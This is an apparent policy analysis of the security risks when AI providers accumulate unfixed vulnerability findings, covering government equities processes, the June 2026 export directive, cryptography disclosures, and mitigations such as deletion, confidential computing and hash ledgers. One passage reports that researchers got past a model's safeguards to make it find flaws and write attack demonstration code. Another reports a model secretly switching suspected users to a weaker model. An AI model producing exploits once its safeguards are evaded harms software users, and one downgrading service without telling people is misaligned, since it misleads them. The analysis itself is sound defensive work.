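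Even some critics accept this defence for a short period. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. But it cites an estimate that openly available models are only six to nine months behind the leading ones, so a longer restriction would keep power with a few companies while doing less and less to stop attackers. It argues for putting the effort into faster patching instead.

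Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that even if Anthropic was right to hold the model back, the public depended on its goodwill, because no regulator could have forced it to do so. The next company might choose differently. CEPA, a policy institute, describes Anthropic as behaving like a regulator that sets the terms of disclosure and access. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has delayed a report to favour a partner, but outsiders would find such a delay hard to detect because the company doesn't explain why it reports one finding before another.

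### Competitors and dependent clients

A provider may find flaws in its competitors' products. Google has faced suspicion about this for years because of its Project Zero team. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's planned fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google could answer that it applied the same 90-day deadline to everyone.

That answer would be less convincing from a provider with a long queue of flaws to report. Anthropic's deadline starts only when it reports a flaw. A provider with the same rule could report a partner's flaws at once, wait a year to report a rival's, and still meet every deadline.

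A provider can also quietly give some customers a worse service. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model passed certain risky requests to an older, weaker model. Anthropic told users when this happened, except when it suspected them of using distillation to copy the model's abilities. According to the Stimson Center, Anthropic apologised after AI researchers objected, and made these switches visible on 11 June. The case didn't involve a security audit, but if an auditor secretly switched to a weaker model in the same way, its client would get a shorter list of flaws and might think its code had improved.

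Clients may find it hard to leave even if they notice. The bank's threat model and its notes on old findings are in the provider's system, and a new scanner would flag many of the same problems again. In the interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Facebook's former security chief says that most companies have no automatic way to switch to another provider's model. Those that can switch often haven't tested how their systems would behave afterwards.

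This gives the provider room to raise prices. Stamos recalls Palo Alto Networks saying that it had spent about a million dollars running Mythos on its code. A bank that had just learned of 50 serious flaws would find it hard to refuse a higher price for the scan that checks its fixes. Competition limits this leverage. A provider that threatened to publish flaws unless a client paid would probably be committing extortion.

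### Betting against a company with a flaw

Someone who knows about a serious flaw before the public does can also make money on the stock market. In 2016 the small security company MedSec found flaws in pacemakers and other heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. MedSec took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that specialises in short selling, instead of telling the manufacturer. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price.

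Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August 2016, leaving out the details an attacker would need. St. Jude's shares fell by about 5% that day. A firm that had shorted $20 million of the shares would have made about $1 million. MedSec's pay depended partly on the profit from Muddy Waters's bet against the shares.

MedSec argued that St. Jude had neglected security for years and would have ignored or buried a private report. St. Jude sued for defamation, and researchers at the University of Michigan disputed part of the evidence. But in January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that the devices' home transmitter had flaws, and St. Jude released a fix. That August the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers, though it knew of no patients harmed through the flaws.

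MedSec's method was probably legal. US insider-trading law generally applies to people who misuse information they have a duty to keep confidential, but MedSec had done its own research and owed St. Jude no such duty. An AI provider that traded on findings from a client's private scan would break its promises to the client and would probably break the law. Trading on findings from its own scans of public code would be closer to what MedSec did. If the provider found a serious flaw in an open-source library and knew that a listed company's main product depended on that library, the law would be less clear.

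MedSec also had to study one manufacturer's devices by hand, whereas a provider could search its whole collection for the flaw most likely to move a share price. There is no evidence that any AI provider has done this. A dishonest employee at the provider or one of its triage firms seems a more likely culprit than the company itself. HackerOne caught its employee because the employee contacted customers, but someone who traded on a finding wouldn't have to contact anyone.

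### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

A government has a stronger reason than any company to leave a flaw unfixed. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, Dean Ball points out that governments are the only legitimate organisations that sometimes benefit when the world's software is insecure, because they use flaws for spying and cyberattacks. Ball wants his government to have these abilities, but he sees its interest in insecure software as a reason not to give it sole control over models like Mythos.

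The United States manages the conflict through the rules it published in 2017, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An "equity" here is an agency's interest in what happens to a flaw. If an analyst at the NSA found the é flaw, the process would work like this:

1. The NSA would submit the flaw to a secretariat, which the NSA itself runs, and recommend either disclosing it or keeping it.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat would notify the other agencies. These include the CIA, but also the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments.
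3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw would have five business days to agree or object. The Treasury would have good reason to object if the NSA wanted to keep a flaw in banks' software.
4. If the agencies disagreed, their experts would have seven business days to settle the matter. If they failed, a board with members from ten departments and agencies would decide, by majority vote if necessary.
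5. An agency that disputed the decision could take it to the National Security Council, which advises the president.
6. If the decision was to disclose, the government would tell the maintainers, within seven business days if possible. If it was to keep the flaw, the board would reconsider every year.

The agencies weigh how many people use the software, how much harm the flaw could do, how useful it would be for intelligence and how likely others are to find it. AI auditing should make the last factor count more heavily in favour of disclosure. If a foreign government with a similar model is likely to find the same flaw within months, keeping it secret gives the NSA a brief advantage and leaves American banks exposed.

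Outsiders can't check whether the agencies have changed their decisions in this way. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 financial year, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years, but it didn't say how many it kept. A board used to numbers like these would also struggle if an agency brought it a thousand flaws from an AI auditor in a month.

Ball writes that no other major cyber power is known to have a similar process, but Britain's intelligence agency GCHQ described its own in 2018.

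The American process covers flaws that government agencies discover or acquire, so it doesn't apply to the findings on Anthropic's servers. It would normally apply if Anthropic gave a finding to the NSA, but the rules make an exception where an agreement with a private or foreign partner restricts what the government may disclose. A government decision to keep the flaw secret wouldn't stop Anthropic from telling the maintainers. The process is a presidential policy, so a president can change it without Congress.

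The NSA may not need Anthropic's findings. CEPA mentions reports that the agency uses Mythos, which would let it search the same open-source code itself. As Stamos understands it, such work runs in Amazon's top-secret cloud. If so, Anthropic probably can't see what the agency finds. Flaws the agency finds this way do fall under the Equities Process.

### What the law could force a provider to do

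The American government could use several laws to obtain a provider's findings. Investigators with a warrant can demand data that a customer has stored with a technology company, and a 2018 law extends such demands to data that an American company controls in other countries. They could therefore demand a German bank's findings from an American provider even if the findings were stored on a server in Frankfurt. A court can also forbid the provider from telling the bank about the demand. But both powers are meant for criminal investigations and don't entitle an agency to collect software flaws in general.

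Forcing a provider to keep a finding secret would be harder. The government can generally classify only information it owns, produces or controls, and the First Amendment makes it difficult to stop an American company from publishing its own research. Export controls are the most plausible tool, because they can restrict sending technical information to foreigners, and many open-source maintainers live abroad. But the current rules on hacking software exempt information shared to get a flaw fixed.

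| Power | What it could do | Known use on AI providers |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant for stored data | Obtain one client's findings in a criminal case | No public case involving findings |
| Foreign intelligence surveillance order | Secretly obtain data about a foreign power or its agents | No public case involving findings |
| Defense Production Act, which Congress must renew periodically | Require a company to supply information | Reports on model training and safety under a 2023 order, since revoked |
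| Export controls | Stop foreigners from using a model or, in theory, receiving a finding | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Informal request | Delay access or research without a legal order | Mythos Preview and cryptography research, both in 2026 |

So far the government seems to have relied mostly on informal requests. In spring 2026 Anthropic asked the White House whether it could give Mythos Preview to more operators of critical infrastructure, and the White House refused. Ball found no formal procedure and no particular legal authority behind the refusal. Just Security puts the number of organisations affected at 70. CEPA attributes the refusal to security risks, while Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that officials also cited a shortage of computing power. Anthropic's larger expansion in June suggests that the refusal delayed these organisations' access by a month or two.

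In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also agreed to join the federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that President Trump had ordered on 2 June. The company didn't say whether it would share flaws that maintainers hadn't yet fixed. If it does, the government could build its own collection of unfixed flaws without using any of the powers in the table.

### The export directive of June 2026

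Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. That Friday, a US government directive barred every foreign national from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no details of the security concern. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

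The directive also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner as exporting it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation and advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks.

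The dispute began after researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that demonstrated an attack. Amazon reported this to senior White House officials. As Anthropic understood it, the researchers had mostly asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which is what an honest client asks an auditor to do.

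Anthropic reported that the weaker models it tested could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Stamos agreed and helped to organise an open letter against the ban. He compared it with the grounding of an aircraft, where the manufacturer can learn from published rules what went wrong and how to fix it. He thought officials might have overreacted to something they didn't fully understand, or might have been punishing a company they disliked. Anthropic was already in conflict with the Defense Department, but no public evidence shows which explanation is right.

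The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after almost three weeks' absence. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

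The interruption probably did limited damage to security work. Fable had been public for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. Mythos 5 users lost the strongest model for at least two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer than some American ones, but partners could still use Anthropic's other, weaker models. Stamos thought that a sudden ban on Claude Opus 4.8, which many companies had built into their systems, would have caused serious failures around the world.

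A longer-lasting effect came from the new filter Anthropic trained to satisfy the government. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging and passes them to Opus 4.8. A programmer who asks Fable to check a payment system for flaws may therefore get the weaker model's answer.

The directive didn't affect the findings Anthropic already held. A longer ban could have left the company knowing about a large number of flaws while its clients lost the model they were using to fix them. Foreign clients have the most reason to worry, because a single letter cut them off. The Stimson Center warns that some countries may turn to Chinese models instead, which would expose them to another government's decisions.

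### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its model had helped to discover. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and one on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk.

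The companies handled the next discoveries very differently. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

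Telling the government first is easier to defend for a mathematical weakness in an algorithm than for the é flaw. The payment library's maintainers can correct one line of code, but a mathematical weakness affects every program that uses the algorithm, and all of them have to switch to a different one. A government can organise such a switch, and the US government publishes many cryptographic standards. But the NSA, which advises the country on protecting its secrets, also breaks other countries' codes, so it could benefit from knowing about a weakness before everyone else.

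The public got mixed messages. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two official notices from 2 December. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Outsiders couldn't judge which description was more accurate without the name of an algorithm.

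They could still lose money. Bitcoin fell sharply after the official warning, then rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement before falling back. The statement left open whether the type of cryptography Bitcoin relies on was secure. Anyone at the companies or in the government who knew whether it was could have made a much better bet than MedSec's, though no public evidence suggests that anyone did.

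The NSA has also reportedly tried to slow the research. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* carries a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused such work at the agency's request. Google's research nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic paused in October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

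The NSA is considering draft rules that would go further, requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and letting the agency see any significant finding first. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to decide who sees such work and when.

According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. A pause would help by preventing the results from being produced in the first place. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that testing cryptography makes it stronger. The joint statement cites her view that slowing legitimate research won't stop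 adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Two of the companies found weaknesses separately within months, which supports her, although they haven't said whether these were the same weaknesses. If China's researchers are years behind, a short pause could protect people while they switch to the newer standards, but if the researchers are only months behind, it would mostly delay the warning.

### Compulsory reporting in China and Europe

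The NSA's "first look" would resemble a rule that China already has. Since September 2021, companies that make software or network equipment for the Chinese market have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rule also restricts publishing details before a fix exists and forbids sending unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

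*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, found that these reports also reach an office of the Ministry of State Security, which conducts espionage. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese hackers' use of zero-days. That is plausible, but nobody has publicly traced a particular attack to a report filed under the rule.

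China takes early reporting of software flaws to the government seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a critical flaw in Log4j, an open-source library used worldwide, and told its maintainers. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it hadn't told the government promptly.

The rule can also cover flaws that an American provider finds. If Anthropic reported a flaw to a Chinese manufacturer, the manufacturer would have to tell the ministry within two days, probably long before it had a fix. So Anthropic would have to choose between leaving the product's users exposed and informing a government that might use the flaw.

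The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is narrower. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report a flaw in their products only if they have reliable evidence that attackers are already using it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

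More than 50 security experts objected to an earlier draft in an October 2023 open letter. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a live list of software with unfixed flaws, which would attract thieves and tempt governments to use the flaws for spying. They also thought 24 hours was too short because manufacturers would seldom have a fix by then. The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but lets the national teams delay passing on a report when doing so would be too risky.

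| | China | European Union | US Equities Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Makers of software and network equipment | Manufacturers of digital products | Government agencies |
| Which flaws | Flaws in their own products | Flaws that attackers are already using | Flaws not publicly known that an agency finds or acquires |
| First deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours | As soon as practicable |
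| Who receives the report | The industry ministry, which shares it | A national security team and ENISA | Other agencies with an interest |

The experts' warning applies to any large collection of unfixed flaws, including an AI provider's, but the European collection should stay comparatively small. The law doesn't cover most of Anthropic's findings, because Anthropic didn't make the software and nobody is known to be attacking it. The flaws that do reach the European platform are more urgent, because a thief would know that each had already worked in a real attack. That is true of very few of the candidates in Anthropic's queue.

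## Ways to keep fewer findings and protect the rest

A thief or a government can take only the findings that a provider still has. A smaller collection therefore limits the damage even if every other defence fails, but shrinking it can leave dangerous flaws unfixed for longer.

### Searching only as fast as maintainers can fix

Anthropic paces its reports so that maintainers can keep up, but it finds flaws much faster than they fix them and stores the surplus on its own servers. Even by the lower estimate of how many candidates are real, the models find about 22 real flaws a day in open-source software, while maintainers release about three patches. Anthropic would have to search about 85% less to stop the collection from growing.

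Searching less would leave more flaws for attackers to find first, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Suppose the payment library has 100 flaws, five critical, and its maintainers can fix ten a month. If the provider finds all 100 at once, the maintainers fix the critical ones in the first month and the rest by the tenth. If it finds ten a month, they still finish in the tenth month. An outside attacker faces the same number of open flaws either way, but with the slower search the provider never holds more than ten of them.

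With a slow search, maintainers can no longer fix the worst flaws first. The search finds critical flaws in no particular order, so the average one stays open until the fifth or sixth month. A provider can partly offset this by starting with the riskiest files, which Anthropic's model already identifies. The provider could also search everything, report the critical flaws, delete the rest and look for them again later. Finding 10,000 flaws again would cost about $5 million at the earlier estimate of $500 each, and the second search would probably miss some.

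Slower searching makes the most sense for projects that already have months of unfixed reports. If a browser's developers can patch hundreds of flaws in a month, the provider should search at full speed, because the findings won't stay useful to a thief for long.

### Reporting sooner and sending a patch

Maintainers struggle to handle so many reports in secret. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, describes the private process at several large open-source projects as "bursting at the seams", even though these projects keep flaws secret for at most 90 days. In the same mailing-list discussion, Tarreau (2026) argues that secrecy now harms users because it leaves them exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. Tarreau releases fixes quickly and leaves unnecessary details out of the accompanying notes.

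The Linux kernel's developers require anyone who finds a flaw with AI's help to treat it as public, because researchers who use AI keep finding the same flaws, often on the same day (*Security bugs*, Linux kernel documentation). The reporter withholds only the demonstration of the attack, which the developers can request privately. Coopersmith (2026) notes that the makers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, which help computers look up internet addresses, seem to agree that secrecy has become less useful.

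Stanley's summary of the debate includes the counter-argument that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying someone else could find a flaw with the same model is like saying anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. AISLE's cheap scan of FreeBSD weakens the point about expense, but people still had to sort through its results, so keeping hard-to-find flaws secret probably still offers protection.

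Immediate publication suits the Linux kernel better than the payment library, because the kernel has many paid developers, while a small library's maintainers might take weeks to respond. Publishing the flaw without the demonstration wouldn't help much, because anyone who read that the library counts characters instead of bytes could write the attack in minutes. A provider should report flaws in a project like this privately and at once.

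A patch sent with the report can shorten the wait. Anthropic includes one when its tools produce one, and labels it to show where it came from. Suppose maintainers need three hours to write a fix but only one to check someone else's. If one patch in five is wrong and they have to write that fix themselves, each flaw takes 1.6 hours on average, so they can fix almost twice as many. This assumes they notice the bad patches, which can pass automated checks.

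### Deleting findings after the fix

Once the bank has installed the fix for the é flaw, the provider no longer needs the instructions for attacking the old code. It could delete them and keep only the dates it found and closed the flaw, and a log of who opened the record. Mozilla needed this kind of information to work out what its intruder had seen.

Deleting findings does little to protect open-source software, because Anthropic usually publishes the details of a flaw about a month after the patch. It does more to protect private code, because a bank, for example, may have made the same mistake in another program that nobody has checked.

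A rule that deletes findings after the fix would leave the list of accepted risks, which are flaws the bank has chosen not to fix. The bank could keep that list on its own computers and give it to the scanner only while a scan runs. This would be less convenient, and an intruder watching during the scan could still copy the list.

### How linux-distros limits its secrets

Makers of Linux-based operating systems, including Debian, Red Hat and Amazon, already share details of unfixed flaws on a private mailing list called linux-distros. Under the rules in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, anyone who reports a flaw there must propose a publication date no more than 14 days away, and preferably less than seven.

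The list's server encrypts each message separately for every member. Members may tell only colleagues who need the information to fix the flaw, and may not warn their customers early. If a member leaks something, it must tell the list urgently, investigate, and report exactly what got out. To join, an organisation needs at least a year's record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public, which keeps out companies that only want early warnings.

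Openwall (2026) also publishes how long each secret lasted. The list received 139 reports between January and October 2026. Half of them stayed secret for less than a week, and the average was 8.62 days. Over the 304 days, this means that only about four reports were secret at any one time:

139 × 8.62 ÷ 304 ≈ 4

If Anthropic found 91 candidates a day and kept each one for 8.62 days, it would have about 785 at a time instead of 32,879.

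Members don't always keep to the limit. In nine of the ten months, at least one report stayed secret past 14 days, though sometimes only by a few hours. The longest period of secrecy was almost 58 days. The sender had asked for 90, and it ended with a public post dismissing the report as "AI slop". Secrecy can also end early. The reporter of a serious Linux flaw called Dirty Frag planned five days of secrecy in May, but the details were public four hours later.

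A provider couldn't simply apply the 14-day limit to its own findings. The kernel's developers advise people not to contact the list until a fix has been accepted, so the 14 days usually cover preparing updates, not the months it can take to write the fix. But a provider could adopt the duty to report leaks and publish how long it keeps each finding after discovering it.

### Keeping the findings with the client

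A client can keep its findings from a provider by running the auditor on its own computers with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The best such models are some months behind the leading ones, so the client would probably find fewer flaws. It would also have to guard the findings itself. A hospital with two IT staff might do this worse than a large provider, though a thief who broke in would get only that hospital's findings.

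The client could use existing software around the model instead of building its own. The seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, that ended in August 2025, have released their systems as open-source software. In the final, these systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones. However, they relied heavily on hosted models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a bank that runs one of these systems still sends code to a provider unless it substitutes an open-weight model.

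Clients that need a hosted model can limit what the provider stores. Zero data retention would protect past scans, but not scans that happen while an intruder is watching. The intruders at F5 stayed for at least a year, and in that time they could have copied a year's scans from a provider that stored nothing. A customer-managed key lets a client cut off access to stored findings, but only after the client learns of the break-in. Until then, the provider's systems can decrypt the findings, and so can an intruder who controls those systems. *Claude Security* offers neither protection.

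Confidential computing aims to stop even the people who run a server from reading the data on it. For an audit of the bank's code, it would work like this:

1. The provider publishes the auditor's program and the program's digital fingerprint.
2. It runs the program on a processor that encrypts the program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The processor computes the fingerprint of the program it is running and signs the result with a key from the chip's maker. Engineers call this attestation.
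4. The bank checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints. If they match, it encrypts its code so that only this program can read it.
5. The program audits the code and encrypts the findings for the bank.

An administrator who looked at the server's memory would see only scrambled data. But they could see when the bank ran a scan, how long it took and how much data went in and out. A long answer to a small code change might suggest that the auditor had found something. The administrator could also stop the scan.

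Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe. If the published program sent a copy of every finding to the provider, the fingerprints would still match, so someone has to read the program first. It's also hard to protect a chip from people who can touch it. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the keys used for attestation, and with them could make an unprotected computer look like a protected one.

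The same technique could let a provider run its secret model on a client's computers without giving the client the weights. But the client would then have the physical access that TEE.fail requires, so the provider would risk its model to protect the client's findings.

| Arrangement | What an intruder at the provider gets in a day | What an intruder gets in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted storage | All stored findings | All stored findings and a year's new ones |
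| Zero data retention | One day's scans | A year's scans |
| Customer-managed key | All findings, until clients disable their keys | The same |
| Confidential computing, with findings stored by the client | The times and sizes of scans | The same, unless the intruder defeats the chip or the program |
| Open-weight model on the client's computers | Nothing | Nothing |

### Dividing the findings among several holders

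A second auditor catches flaws that the first one misses, but also creates another copy of most of the findings. Suppose again that a program contains 1,000 flaws, each auditor misses 20% of them, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Suppose also that thieves have a 2% chance of stealing the findings from each auditor's provider in a year, and that the flaws stay unfixed all year.

| Arrangement | Flaws found | Average number stolen per year | Most that one theft exposes |
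|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor reads everything | 800 | 16 | 800 |
| Two auditors read everything | 880 | 32 | 800 |
| Each auditor reads half the code | 800 | 16 | 400 |

The second auditor finds 80 more flaws but doubles the average number stolen. It is still a good choice for a client that fixes flaws quickly. If each flaw stays open for a month instead of a year, the average number of open flaws stolen falls from 32 to fewer than three. A client that can't keep up with its first auditor's findings should fix those flaws before it hires another auditor.

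Giving each auditor half of the code limits how much a single theft could expose, but neither auditor would see a flaw that depends on how the halves work together. A client could instead use one hosted auditor and run a different, open-weight model on its own computers, which provides a second opinion without giving the client's findings to a second provider.

A provider can also store each client's findings separately and encrypt them with separate keys. This helps only if no employee or program can open all the stores at once, and CodeRabbit's single key to a million repositories shows how easily such access can arise. But if the provider can't search across clients, it won't notice when a flaw it found in shared code for one bank also affects 30 others.

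Two-person access requires a second employee's approval before anyone opens a finding. This would make secret browsing harder, but it might not have stopped HackerOne's dishonest employee. That employee's job was to read reports, so a colleague would have approved most of the requests as normal work. Giving each employee access only to the findings assigned to them, and limiting how many they can open in a day, would probably help more.

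### Anthropic's hash ledger

Anthropic's public ledger of hash commitments lets outsiders check that the company hasn't rewritten a finding. It uses a formula called SHA-3-512, which turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of 128 letters and digits. For the é flaw, the process would work as follows:

1. Anthropic writes the finding in a fixed format, with the fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them. A simplified version would be `{"bug_class":"oob-write","location":"name.c","project":"paylib"}`, where "oob-write" means writing outside the program's memory.
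2. It computes the hash of this text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one.
3. It publishes the hash and a date, without naming the library.
4. After it reports the flaw to the maintainers, it adds the severity ratings, the date of discovery and the finding's status.
5. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the text. Anyone can then compute the hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

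Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text, so an attacker has to guess a text, compute its hash and check whether the two hashes match. That would be easy with the simplified version. If there were 680 possible projects with 1,000 files each and 50 types of flaw, a laptop could try all 34 million combinations within minutes.

The real text is much harder to guess, because Anthropic also includes the time of creation and a detailed description of the flaw. An attacker would have to get every character right. Even someone who had found the é flaw independently would describe it in different words and get a different hash.

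The ledger can't show when Anthropic found a flaw. The company takes the listed date from its own records and warns that this date may be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. An outsider can be sure only that the hashed text existed by the time someone saved a copy of the ledger containing its hash.

The ledger also doesn't show that the list is complete. It had 7,349 entries on 2 November, when Anthropic had 37,966 candidates, so at least 30,617 candidates had no entry. Anthropic lists only findings that it has reported or plans to report, so it wouldn't have to list a flaw that it decided to keep for its own use or give only to a government. It can also withdraw an entry before revealing the finding, and outsiders then see only the hash, the date and the withdrawal.

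A hash also doesn't show how safely Anthropic stores the text, because it would stay the same if a thief copied the finding. Anthropic has to keep the exact text, but it could keep it on a computer with no network connection until it publishes the finding. An intruder on its network couldn't reach that copy, though the maintainers and triage firms would still need their own.

### Outside audits and breach notices

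An independent auditor could check three things the ledger can't show: whether it matches Anthropic's internal database, whether deleted findings are really gone, and whether employees opened findings they had no reason to read. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of AI companies that would cover the theft of models and users' data.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and set the second as the near-term goal for the leading companies. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they get more access to confidential information. Only the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two aren't yet feasible. An audit of a scanner would therefore be good at finding careless storage, but a company determined to hide a list of flaws might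 still succeed.

Audits can also go out of date within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic reviews with continuous automatic checks. To avoid creating another place where findings could be stolen, auditors could inspect sensitive records on the provider's premises and leave with only their conclusions.

If a theft happens anyway, clients need to hear about it quickly, but the usual laws don't guarantee that. European privacy law sets a 72-hour deadline for telling regulators about a breach of personal data, but a description of the é flaw contains no personal data. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose an attack within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors, and the government can ask for a delay. The Justice Department approved one for F5, whose customers learned of the break-in 67 days after the company detected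 it.

Clients can put a stricter duty to notify them in their contracts. A useful notice would tell the bank which of its findings the thief opened, when, and whether they included working attacks, so the provider would need a separate access log for each finding. An early notice would let the bank revoke the scanner's access and watch its most exposed systems, even if some details were missing or turned out to be wrong. Open-source maintainers usually have no contract with the provider, so the provider would have to promise publicly to warn them too.

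### Rules for critical suppliers in finance

Banks already have to manage the risks from their technology suppliers. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required this since January 2025. Shelby notes that DORA treats an AI system supporting a financial service like any other technology, so a bank must test the system, report incidents and oversee the supplier.

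DORA also lets European supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. The supervisors can demand documents, inspect suppliers and fine those that won't cooperate. Their security recommendations aren't binding, but as a last resort national authorities can make banks stop using a supplier that ignores them.

The supervisors named the first 19 of these suppliers in November 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the list covers cloud companies, data centres, network providers and makers of financial technology. It includes no specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, though that will probably change. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December expected such developers to come under direct supervision.

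ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the supervisors identified critical providers by starting with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. An AI provider could be harder to notice in these registers if banks use its model through a cloud company or a security vendor.

In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. It has named nine so far, according to Wraight (2026), *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The first four, designated in July 2026, were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Their duties, listed in Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, include testing how they would cope with a disaster and reporting incidents to regulators and affected firms. The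 duty to tell affected firms would be valuable if findings were stolen.

No specialist AI developer is on the British list either. Google and Microsoft are on it, and both also run AI auditors, but the regulators oversee only the specific services that many financial firms depend on. A bank can't assume that those services include a code scanner.

Both sets of rules also exist mainly to keep the financial system running. They could push an AI provider to protect a bank's findings, but they don't give the maintainers of the payment library a right to be told about a theft. Every bank that uses the library depends on those maintainers to fix it.
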